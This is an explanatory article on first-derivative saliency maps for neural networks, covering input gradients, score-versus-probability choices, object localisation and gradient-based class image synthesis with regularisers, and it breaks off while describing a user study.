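# First-derivative saliency: explaining neural network predictions by the gradient of the output with respect to the input

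## What does the gradient of an output with respect to an input measure?

First-derivative saliency is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. It differentiates one number that the network produces, such as the score for the class "dog", with respect to every number in the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. The derivatives show how strongly the score would respond to a slight change in each part of the input. Researchers usually display the sizes of the derivatives as an image called a saliency map, in which bright pixels mark where the score is most sensitive. For text, the same calculation gives a sensitivity score for each word.

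*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the method to networks that classify photographs. The method takes little computation and works on any differentiable network. Interpreting the result takes care, because a large derivative at a pixel does not mean that the pixel contributed much to the score.

### The network as a function

Mathematically, a trained network is a function. Its input is a list of numbers x = (x1, x2, …, xd), such as the pixel values of an image. A classifier's output is a list of class scores, also called logits, one for each class. A score can be any real number, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A further function, the softmax, turns the scores S into probabilities that sum to one:

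P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The softmax function turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every class's score appears in the denominator, so the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "wolf" dropped. The derivative of a class score measures the input's effect on that class alone, without the influence of other classes that enters the derivative of a probability. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that assign importance scores to inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the class score as the quantity to explain.

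The network computes its scores from the input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result, z, through an activation function. A common activation function is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Its derivative is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so no gradient passes through a unit whose z is negative.

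The derivative of a function of one variable is the slope of its graph. A function of many inputs has one partial derivative per input, which is the rate at which the output changes when only that input changes. The gradient is the vector of these partial derivatives. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input. One backward pass gives every partial derivative of the chosen output, even if the input has hundreds of thousands of pixels.

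Most people know backpropagation from training, where it computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of the network's error) with respect to the weights. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) explains that this gradient shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. First-derivative saliency instead holds the weights fixed at their trained values and differentiates a class score with respect to the input. These derivatives describe how the score would change if the image or sentence were slightly different.

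### The gradient as a local set of weights

The gradient is easiest to interpret for a linear classifier, whose score is S(x) = wᵀx + b. The term wᵀx is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Raising x_i by one unit raises the score by w_i, whatever the input is. If the inputs share a common scale, as pixels do, the size of a weight is a reasonable measure of how much its pixel matters to the class. Simonyan and colleagues start from this case and ask what can replace w in a deep network, whose score is a highly non-linear function of the image.

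Their answer is the first-order Taylor expansion. Near one particular input x0, a differentiable function behaves almost like a linear one:

S(x) ≈ S(x0) + wᵀ(x − x0) = wᵀx + b

Here w is the gradient of S at x0, and b = S(x0) − wᵀx0 is a constant. The gradient thus acts like the weights of a linear model, but only near x0. The gradient changes from image to image, and the approximation around x0 worsens as x moves away. As x approaches x0, the error shrinks faster than the distance between them, so the formula is reliable for very small changes, though this does not establish how small they must be.

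Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, checked on artificial data whether such derivatives recover known slopes. They generated 10,000 observations from the formula

Y = cos(X1) + sin(X2) + 2·X3 + X4 + X5/100 + noise

and trained a small ReLU network to predict Y. They then squared the network's input derivatives, averaged them over the training data and took the square root. X3 came out twice as important as X4, in line with its coefficient, and X5 came out negligible. This is an easy test. The five terms simply add up, so the slope for one input never depends on another, and in most networks of practical interest it does.

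### An example with two inputs

Consider a tiny network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

f(x1, x2) = 3·ReLU(x1 − 2·x2) + ReLU(x2)

At the input (4, 1), the first unit receives 4 − 2 = 2 and the second receives 1. Both values are positive, so each unit passes its value on unchanged, and the output is 3·2 + 1 = 7.

Backpropagation starts at the output. The output changes by 3 for each unit of change in the first ReLU and by 1 for each unit of change in the second. Both ReLUs are active, so each has derivative 1. The input x1 reaches only the first ReLU, with weight 1, so the output's derivative with respect to x1 is 3·1 = 3. The input x2 reaches the first ReLU with weight −2 and the second with weight 1, so the derivative with respect to x2 is 3·(−2) + 1·1 = −5. The gradient at (4, 1) is therefore (3, −5).

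Raising x1 by 0.1 confirms the first entry: f(4.1, 1) = 3·2.1 + 1 = 7.3, an increase of 0.3. Training would instead use derivatives with respect to the network's weights. For example, the derivative of f with respect to the weight 3 at x1 = 4 is 2, the value of the unit that the weight multiplies.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the Taylor approximation is exact within each piece. As long as x1 exceeds 2·x2 and x2 is positive, f equals 3·x1 − 5·x2. Outside that region the formula can be badly wrong. At (0, 1) it gives −5, but the first unit has switched off and the true output is 1. At (1, 1) the gradient is (0, 1), so x1 appears to have no importance, although a large enough increase in x1 would turn the unit back on.

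### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much a small change in an input would affect the output. People who ask why a network gave a high score often want to know each input's contribution instead, which is how much of the score that input supplied. The simplest estimate of contribution, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. Another estimate sets an input to zero and records the change in the output. The measures compare as follows at (4, 1).

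| Input | Value | Derivative | Derivative × value | Change in f if the input becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | −6 |
| x2 | 1 | −5 | −5 | +5 |

x2 matters more by the size of the derivative, but x1 matters more by either estimate of contribution. The products 12 and −5 add up to the output, 7. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, show that such products always add up to the output in ReLU networks without biases, because multiplying the whole input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Squared derivatives instead add up to the squared length of the gradient, here 9 + 25 = 34. Montavon and colleagues use the example of a network that detects cars. Sensitivity concerns what would make an image more or less a car, whereas contribution concerns what makes it a car in the first place.

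The last column of the table also shows a problem with estimating contribution. Gradient times input assigns x1 a contribution of 12, but setting x1 to zero lowers the output by only 6, because the first unit becomes inactive halfway through that change. An estimate of contribution depends on the reference input (the baseline) and on the path from it to the actual input. Sensitivity needs no baseline, so it is better defined than contribution, though often less interesting.

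Sensitivity and contribution differ even in a linear classifier, as *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out. The classifier's score is a sum of products x_p·w_p over the pixels p. Its sensitivity to a pixel depends only on the weight w_p, so it is the same for every image. The pixel's contribution is the whole product x_p·w_p, which is zero when the pixel's value is zero, however large the weight.

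Sensitivity scores and gradient-times-input scores can differ widely in a trained network. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a standard model of chaos. The system's path is shaped like a butterfly's two wings. Near the middle, a slight nudge can send the forecast into the other wing, so the derivatives with respect to x and y are large there. But x and y are themselves close to zero, so gradient times input gives them small scores. Over 500 sampled states, the correlation between the sensitivity scores and the scores from gradient times input and related methods lay between −0.08 and 0.02. It rose to at most 0.35 when the team ignored signs and compared only magnitudes. Since the system's equations are known, the team could also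 compute the true counterpart of each kind of score. Each method correlated best with the counterpart of its own family, so the disagreement doesn't mean that either family is wrong. The counterpart for sensitivity corresponds to adjoint sensitivity, which weather forecasters already use.

In the same experiment, the network predicted held-out data almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999), but Higgs and colleagues found that its derivatives could differ most from the physical ones in the regions where it forecast best. An input gradient therefore describes the network, which may have learned the right outputs with the wrong slopes. Sarpong and Commey caution that gradient-based scores support causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose, which few studies state. Researchers can raise one input to a network and leave the rest alone, but in a patient or a weather system the other quantities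 would usually change too.

Montavon and colleagues use "explanation" only for the features of one example that led to a decision, and "interpretation" for translating a whole concept, such as a class, into a form that people can inspect. A saliency map is an explanation in this sense, because it applies to one image and one class. To interpret a class, one can start from a blank image and adjust its pixels along the gradient until the class score is high. The resulting image shows how the network represents the class rather than why it made a decision about a particular photograph.

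### Origins

The idea is older than deep learning. Engineers and statisticians had long used what they called sensitivity analysis to study how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. In April 1991 the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* published *NEURAL NETS TELL WHY*, an article that applied the technique to a neural network and included the code in C. An input counted as a key factor if a small change in it caused a drastic change in an output. A year later Hashem (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions*, derived expressions for the first and second derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs.

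Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) used the term "saliency map" with a different meaning in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*. They trained networks on brain scans, 64 for each of two tasks, and defined the saliency of a point in the brain as how much the training error increases when that point is removed from the input. Their kind of map describes a network and its whole training set, whereas a modern saliency map describes one prediction. The map highlighted the visual cortex for a task involving rapid eye movements and the primary sensory-motor cortex for a finger movement task.

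*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter et al., 2010) turned the gradient into a general method for explaining single predictions. Its explanation vector is the derivative, at the input being explained, of the probability that the input does *not* belong to its predicted class. A positive entry means that increasing the feature would make the predicted class less likely. For two-class problems, the paper used a simpler definition, the gradient of the probability of the positive class, p(x) = P(Y = 1 | x).

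In their main experiment, Baehrens and colleagues predicted whether chemicals cause mutations in DNA. They had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by how often it contains each of 142 molecular substructures. Their classifier was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that outputs probabilities, not a neural network. After training on 2,000 compounds, it reached an area under the curve of 0.84 on the other 4,512 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). They then computed the gradient for every test compound and ranked the substructures by their mean derivative. Of ten substructures that chemists knew to cause mutations, nine came close to the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth, which occurred in very few compounds, ranked 81st. Five substructures known to counteract mutagenicity had a mean rank of 138 out of 142.

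Epoxides, a group of reactive ring structures, generally make a compound mutagenic, and the derivative was positive in most compounds that contained them. In steroids it was slightly negative, a difference that a single ranking would have hidden. Toxicologists had established in the 1980s that steroids are immune to this effect, but nobody had given the model that information. The result is good evidence that gradients can reveal a local exception that averages conceal. It is weaker evidence that gradients describe a model correctly in general, because agreement with chemistry requires both an accurate model and an accurate explanation, and a disagreement would not have shown which was wrong. The derivative also describes an infinitesimal change in the count of a substructure, whereas a molecule can only gain or lose a whole one.

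Baehrens and colleagues also identified a case in which the gradient fails. Suppose one class occupies the middle of a line and the other class lies on both sides of it. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre, so the derivative there is zero, even though only position along the line determines the class. Second derivatives can recover the relevant direction there, but they are also zero where the probability is completely flat. Simonyan and colleagues cited this work as a similar earlier technique when they applied the derivative to convolutional networks, using the class score instead of the probability.

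## How is a saliency map computed for an image classifier?

Simonyan and colleagues computed their maps with a single network, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ILSVRC-2013, the 2013 edition of a yearly image-recognition challenge. The network's five convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and three fully connected layers turn the results into a score for each of 1,000 classes. On the challenge's validation images, the highest-scoring class was wrong 39.7% of the time, and the right class was missing from the top five 17.7% of the time. Both error rates were slightly lower than those of the earlier network whose design they adapted.

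### From photograph to map

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a class c. The published maps use the class with the highest score, but any class will do, including a wrong one.
2. Run the image forward through the network, keeping the values of every layer, because the chain rule needs them.
3. Backpropagate the class score S_c to the pixels. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so this gives three derivatives per pixel.
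4. Take the absolute value of every derivative.
5. Keep the largest of the three values at each pixel. In symbols, the map at row i and column j is M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|, where w is the gradient and k runs over the colour channels.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, and average the ten maps. The classifier made its predictions from ten such versions too.

The network needs no training beyond the class labels. But steps 4 to 6 all discard information.

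If a pixel's derivatives are 0.2 for red, −0.9 for green and 0.4 for blue, the map shows 0.9, the largest of their absolute values. A viewer can't tell from this that the score is most sensitive to green, that more green would lower the score, or that brightening all three channels equally would lower it at a rate of only 0.3. A pixel with derivatives of 0.9 in every channel would look the same.

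The largest loss is the sign of the derivative, although the sign is hard to interpret for pixels. A negative derivative means that a brighter pixel would lower the score, but the pixel may still be evidence for the class. For example, a dog's nose may support "dog" because it is black, which makes the derivative there negative. In practice, discarding the sign seems to help. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared ways of processing importance scores and found that gradient-based methods consistently depended on absolute values.

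Averaging the ten maps suppresses detail that appears in only one crop. Because the method takes absolute values before averaging, derivatives with opposite signs in different crops don't cancel, and the pixel stays bright. Display software then usually rescales the values to run from black to white, which removes their overall magnitude. Two maps can therefore look equally bright even if one score is a thousand times more sensitive to the input than the other.

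### Class score or probability

A saliency map can be computed by differentiating either the class score or the probability that the softmax computes from the scores. Simonyan and colleagues used the score. When discussing class images, they explained that a probability also depends on the other classes' scores. For saliency maps, that dependence can be a drawback or an advantage, and the derivative of the softmax shows why.

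Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k)

Now differentiate both sides with respect to the input x. The left side becomes (∂p_c/∂x)/p_c. On the right, the derivative of the logarithm of the sum is Σ_k exp(S_k)∇S_k divided by Σ_k exp(S_k), which equals Σ_k p_k∇S_k. Multiplying through by p_c gives

∂p_c/∂x = p_c(∇S_c − Σ_k p_k∇S_k)

The sum runs over all classes, so the gradient of every class score enters the result. Since the probabilities add up to one, the formula can also be written as a sum of differences between class c and each of its rivals:

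∂p_c/∂x = p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k(∇S_c − ∇S_k)

The scores are again 2, 1 and 0, with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but the classes are now dog, wolf and cat. The table gives made-up derivatives for three pixels.

| Pixel | Dog score | Wolf score | Cat score | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.39 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.33 |

A map of the dog score is brightest at pixel A and black at pixel C. A map of the dog probability is black at A, because a change there raises all three scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is bright at C, where a change lowers only the wolf score and so raises the dog probability.

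The probability gradient also shrinks as p_c approaches 1, because the other p_k approach 0 and so does every term in the sum of differences. If the dog score were 12 instead of 2, pixel B's derivative would fall from 0.39 to about 0.00004.

This harms a single map mainly through rounding. In exact arithmetic, the whole gradient equals p_c(1 − p_c) times a weighted average of the differences, so the shrinking factor is the same for every pixel and rescaling the map removes it. But the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) shows this with a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, to which a network assigned a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The map based on the score highlighted the animal, but the map based on the probability did not. Cai used Grad-CAM, a related method that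 takes gradients at an inner layer instead of at the pixels, but the softmax algebra is the same. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which concerns language models, explains scores instead of probabilities partly because the softmax derivative vanishes for confident predictions.

The argument for using the probability is that a single score means little by itself. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same arbitrary function g(x) to every class score. The softmax cancels g, so the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes by ∇g, which can be anything. Two networks can therefore give the same probabilities for every image but have completely different score maps. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*,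 note that the training loss is computed from the probabilities, so it doesn't determine g. They recommend the probability in general, and the score for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients.

This objection is mathematically sound, but it doesn't explain why score gradients look so orderly in ordinary networks if they could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret, who raise this question themselves, hypothesize that a class score also acts as a rough model of what images of that class look like. In their experiments, gradients became more structured when training brought this implicit model closer to the real distribution of images, and less structured when training moved it further away. If they are right, a score map partly shows what would make the image more typical of its class, which may not be what distinguishes that class from the others.

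Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compared the score and probability gradients on nine networks and the 50,000 ImageNet (ILSVRC) validation images. They shifted every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction a given gradient indicated. Raising the target class's score did not reliably raise its probability or improve accuracy. Following the gradient of the contrast between the class and its rivals, which is proportional to the probability gradient, raised both the most. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found the same pattern, after establishing that the original experiment had allowed changes three times as large as the paper reported. Small steps along the probability gradient are almost guaranteed to raise the probability, so the more informative finding is that raising the score often failed to do so.

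Photographs that fit two classes show the difference most clearly. Cai used one of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The score map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, but the probability map did not. Wang and Wang used a photograph of a black-footed albatross that the network took for a northern fulmar, another seabird, with probabilities of 0.22 for albatross and 0.73 for fulmar. The Grad-CAM score maps for the two species were nearly alike, because both scores depended on the bird. Blurring the regions that the albatross map marked as negative lowered the albatross probability to 0.01, when it should have raised it. Blurring the regions that the contrastive map marked as negative raised the probability to 0.84.

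A score map is better for showing where the network responds to a class at all, and Wang and Wang themselves find that such maps locate objects better. To explain why the network chose one class over others, the probability is the better choice. A third option is to differentiate S_c − S_k, the difference between two class scores. This avoids both the vanishing factor and the arbitrary shared function, but it ignores every other class.

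Published saliency maps differentiate either the class score or the softmax probability. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses the score, and *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the probability. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses one symbol for "probability or logits". Wang and Wang point out that classifiers written in PyTorch, a programming library, usually end before the softmax, so a tool may differentiate the score even when its method was meant for the probability.

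### Finding objects with the map

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, and they tested this by entering the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013. Entrants had to name up to five classes for each photograph and draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the object for each class.

The team used the map to sample foreground and background colours. Thresholding it directly would have worked badly, because the brightest pixels may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. They took foreground colours from pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency (the brightest 5%) and background colours from pixels below the 30% quantile. In an image of 200 by 200 pixels, that makes 2,000 foreground samples and 12,000 background samples, with 26,000 pixels in neither group.

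For each group they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the colours as a few overlapping clusters. The GraphCut algorithm then assigned every pixel to the foreground or the background. It looks for the division in which each pixel's colour fits the model for its side and the border runs between neighbouring pixels with different colours. If the dog's body has the same colour as its face, the foreground spreads from the face to the body. The team kept the largest connected piece of foreground, drew the smallest box that contained it, and repeated the procedure for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes.

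The top-5 error on the test images was 46.4%. The winning entry, which had learned from hand-drawn boxes, had an error of 29.9%. A year earlier, the same team had entered a system that had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset. That system also learned from boxes, and it combined part-based models, which detect an object by its parts, with an older way of encoding image features.

A network trained without bounding boxes thus located objects slightly better than the previous year's purpose-built system, which shows that the maps contain information about position, though it is harder to determine how much. The task penalises wrong classes as well as misplaced boxes, so some of the improvement on the earlier system's 50.0% may come from better classification. GraphCut also contributed to the result, and the paper reports no comparison with a simpler starting point, such as assuming that the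 object is in the middle of the photograph.

### Why a map that finds the object may not explain the decision

A localisation test compares the map with the object's location, but an explanation has to show what the network used, which may not be the object. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A correct explanation of that classifier would fail a localisation test because it would highlight the snow. A map that outlined the animal would pass, but users would not learn from it that the classifier relied on snow.

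Wang and Wang make a similar point with a program that only detects silhouettes. It would do very well if people judged maps by how clearly they show the object, though it contains no information about any classifier. People tend to trust a heatmap that matches the picture, so a sharp outline can persuade them even if it doesn't show what the classifier used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addresses this by randomising a network's weights and checking whether the map changes.

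Cai compares explanation methods without measuring how much their maps overlap the object, and gives an example of a map that is useful because it does not cover the whole object. A network misclassified a tiger shark as a hammerhead. The Grad-CAM map for "hammerhead" highlighted only the tail, whereas the maps for correctly classified sharks covered the whole body. A user might infer that the tail caused the error. This is a guess until someone alters the tail and runs the network again, but a map of the whole shark would not have suggested it.

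### A use in cosmology

Scientists also apply saliency maps to data with no obvious object to find. In *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe*, Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025) trained a convolutional network on 256-by-256-pixel maps of matter from simulated universes. The network estimates numbers instead of choosing a class, so it has no softmax. Two of its outputs are matter's share of the universe's energy density and how strongly that matter clumps together. The team differentiated these two estimates with respect to the pixels to learn whether the network relied on dense clusters, the filaments between them or the nearly empty voids.

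They found the plain saliency maps "less conclusive" than two alternatives, and attributed this to noise and to the derivative being purely local. They continued with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the image. For the matter density, those maps highlighted deep voids and clusters, and thick filaments more than thin ones.

Besides using saliency maps, Lahiry and colleagues removed fine detail, or regions above or below a chosen density, and trained new networks on what was left. Removing the finest detail barely reduced accuracy. Retraining shows where information about the universe is available, but not which of that information the original network used, because a new network can learn to use whatever remains.

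## How can gradients synthesise an image of a class, and what does it show?

A saliency map uses the gradient once, at an existing photograph. The gradient can also guide a search for a new image. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the pixels raises the class score slightly, and repeating this for a few hundred steps, with the gradient recomputed each time, produces an image with a high score. Researchers call this activation maximisation or feature visualisation. It works for a class score and for any unit inside the network.

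Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the technique to find out what the units in hidden layers respond to. The simple alternative is to collect the training images that activate a unit most. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that this leaves open how many images to keep, what they have in common and which part of each image caused the activation. They searched for a single input instead:

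x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation and ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If the norm were not fixed at ρ, the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The team started from random pixels, stepped along the gradient, and after every step rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples.

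Their networks had learned from unlabelled images, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. For each unit they tried nine random starting images. Most led to roughly the same pattern, even though a unit in the third layer is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many separate peaks. Each pattern also activated mostly the unit it was made for.

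Such agreement doesn't prove that a unit responds to only one thing. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, describes a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. The unit is in CaffeNet, a photograph classifier used in many of these experiments. But searches that start from different random images tend to produce similar results, so they can all miss one of the things a unit responds to. One remedy is to sort the training photographs into clusters and start from the average image of each. Another is to activate two units together. Activating "candle" with "castle" gives a quite different picture of candles from activating it with "piano".

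### The class image

Simonyan and colleagues applied the technique to a classifier trained with labels, which has one score per class, so they knew at once which unit to maximise. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty:

I* = argmax S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The penalty is a regulariser, a term that keeps the image within limits, and λ sets its strength. Its derivative is 2λI, so a step of gradient ascent with step size η is

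I ← I + η(∇S_c(I) − 2λI) = (1 − 2ηλ)I + η∇S_c(I)

Each step shrinks the current image's values slightly towards zero and adds a small multiple of the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros. They subtracted the average training image from their network's inputs, so zero represented that average rather than black. They added the average back at the end to display the result. The first step from zero is η∇S_c(0), which is η times the input gradient that a saliency map of the average image would use.

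For a linear score, S_c(I) = wᵀI + b, the gradient is w everywhere. The search stops where w − 2λI = 0, which gives

I* = w/(2λ)

The class image and the gradient then differ only in scale. Erhan and colleagues noted that, similarly, the input that most activates a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's weights.

In a deep network, the gradient varies from image to image, so a class image usually looks nothing like the gradient at a particular photograph. But once the search has converged, the two terms in the update cancel and ∇S_c(I*) = 2λI*, so the class image I* is proportional to the input gradient at I* itself.

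The small network from the first section, f(x1, x2) = 3·ReLU(x1 − 2·x2) + ReLU(x2), shows both this relation and the effect of the starting point. With λ = 1/2, the class image should equal the gradient of f at that image.

| Start | End of the search | Gradient there | Output f | Output minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (3, −6) | (3, −6) | 45 | 22.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |

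The first unit is inactive at (1, 1), so the search doesn't reach the far higher output that activating it would produce. It ends at a local maximum, the point with the highest output in its neighbourhood. Gradient ascent on a real network also guarantees nothing better than a local maximum.

### Maximising the score or the probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the class probability, because the probability can rise when the scores of other classes fall. They also tried maximising the probability and found the resulting images less clear.

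Nguyen and colleagues instead argue for maximising the softmax probability, which selects for features unique to the class. Maximising the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, tends to produce an image that also activates "impala", a similar antelope, and another class's unit can have a higher activation than the target's.

They suspect that the poor images came from difficulty in the optimisation, not from the influence of the other classes. The softmax derivative from the previous section includes the probability as a factor. At a starting image that resembles none of 1,000 classes, that factor may be around 0.001, so the search hardly moves. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well in practice. The search then also stops adding features once the probability is close to 1, whereas the score can keep rising.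 To compare two particular classes, such as impala and hartebeest, one can raise the impala score while lowering the hartebeest score.

### Why unrestricted ascent produces noise

Without a regulariser, the search usually ends in an image that people can't recognise. Nguyen and colleagues show one that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like fine-grained coloured noise. When the search starts from a photograph instead of random pixels, the result can be an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged but gets a different label. In one well-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich".

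The number of pixels explains much of this. CaffeNet's input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values, and the search can change each of them separately. If the derivatives have an average size of 0.05 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 0.004 in the direction of its derivative would raise a linear score by about 31. A shift of 0.004 is about one step of brightness on an ordinary screen. The signs of the derivatives often differ between neighbouring pixels, so the combined change looks like noise. The objective doesn't favour a pepper over such a pattern if both raise the score.

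These images do activate the unit, so the search has worked, but people can't interpret them. Researchers therefore restrict the search to images that people can read, and every restriction adds an assumption that doesn't come from the network.

Nguyen and colleagues express this in terms of probability. The image to look for is one that is likely given the class, and by Bayes' rule

log p(x | c) = log p(c | x) + log p(x) − log p(c)

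The classifier supplies p(c | x). The prior, p(x), is how plausible x is as an image, regardless of what it shows. Leaving out the regulariser amounts to treating all images, including noise, as equally plausible. The penalty λ‖I‖² corresponds to a Gaussian prior in which each pixel varies around its average independently of its neighbours. This prior discourages extreme pixel values but does not favour smooth images over noisy ones.

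### Regularisers and what they assume

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Used as a penalty, it favours images with mostly smooth areas and few edges. Take two rows of four pixels, (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum of squares is 2 for both, so the penalty used by Simonyan and colleagues is the same for each. Their total variations are 3 and 1, so the total variation penalty is lower for the smoother row.

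Blurring makes a similar assumption without a penalty term. The search blurs the image slightly at each step before adding the gradient:

x ← r(x) + η∇h(x)

The operation r can tidy the image in any way and need not be differentiable. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers because earlier methods had produced less recognisable images. A variant blurs the gradient instead of the image.

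Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, and many implementations also rotate and rescale it. This assumes that meaningful features, such as an eye or a wheel, survive small movements. Stripes one pixel wide do not, because a one-pixel shift swaps the light and dark stripes, so one step removes what another added.

With Fourier parametrisation, the search treats the image as a sum of broad and fine waves and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. Usually it also scales the waves, because fine ones are weaker in natural photographs. If a wave of frequency f is scaled by 1/f, the scale affects both the derivative and the resulting change to the image. In plain gradient ascent, a wave ten times finer therefore grows a hundred times more slowly if the output is equally sensitive to both. This changes which maximum the search reaches, but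 not where the maxima are or which images are possible. It assumes that broad structure should form first. Most later evaluations examine the method from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which combines this parametrisation with random shifts, rotations and rescaling.

All these techniques concern the relation between nearby pixels, so the objects can still be in pieces. A synthesised "bell pepper" often shows several scattered fragments of shiny green skin. Nguyen and colleagues see two possible reasons. The network may have learned only local signs of peppers, which are enough to classify them, or it may be easier to add another patch of skin than to assemble a whole pepper by changing individual pixels. The image alone doesn't show which is right. Starting from an average photograph, or favouring changes near the centre, makes the objects more coherent, but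 it also supplies some of the structure that the experiment was meant to find.

### Searching with a generator network

The strongest priors are neural networks. Nguyen and colleagues' survey describes their earlier work, in which they trained a generator G, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The codes came from one of CaffeNet's later layers, and the generator learned to reconstruct the photographs that had produced them. A second network learned to tell the generator's images from real photographs, which pushed the generator towards realistic output.

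The search then adjusts the code h and leaves both G and the classifier fixed:

h* = argmax a(G(h)) − R(h)

Here a is the activation to maximise and R is a mild penalty on the code. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the classifier's output to the pixels and on through the generator to the code. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels in a coordinated way. The resulting images had more natural colours and more complete objects than any search over pixels had produced. They were also rather alike, and resembled the nine real photographs that activated the unit most. A later version added a learned prior for the codes and random noise at each step, and produced more varied images.

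A realistic picture from such a system is hard to interpret. If the synthesised volcano has smoke above it, the smoke may matter to the classifier, or the generator may add smoke to every volcano. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful prior increases the risk of misleading images, but one of their experiments suggests that the prior doesn't completely override the classifier. They trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels in the wrong order, and the images they synthesised for it also had the wrong colours, although the generator had learned from ordinary photographs. They propose using the method to find such bugs, which accuracy figures might not reveal. The experiment doesn't test whether every object in the picture comes from the classifier.

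### Do the images separate causes from correlates?

The main argument for synthesising images, made by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, is that optimisation separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely occurs alongside the causes. If the photographs that most activate a unit all show a bird on a branch, the unit may respond to the bird, the branch or both. A search that starts from noise should add a branch only if the branch raises the activation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) quote Olah and colleagues' claim among the expectations they set out to examine.

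The argument is sound for a search without a prior, but people can't interpret the images it produces. With a prior, the branch can reappear for reasons unrelated to the unit. The claim also implies that someone who has seen the synthesised images should be able to predict what the unit will do, which can be tested.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on units of Inception-V1, a network trained on ImageNet. Each unit was a feature map (the output of one filter) averaged over all positions in the image. Participants saw reference images that activated the unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

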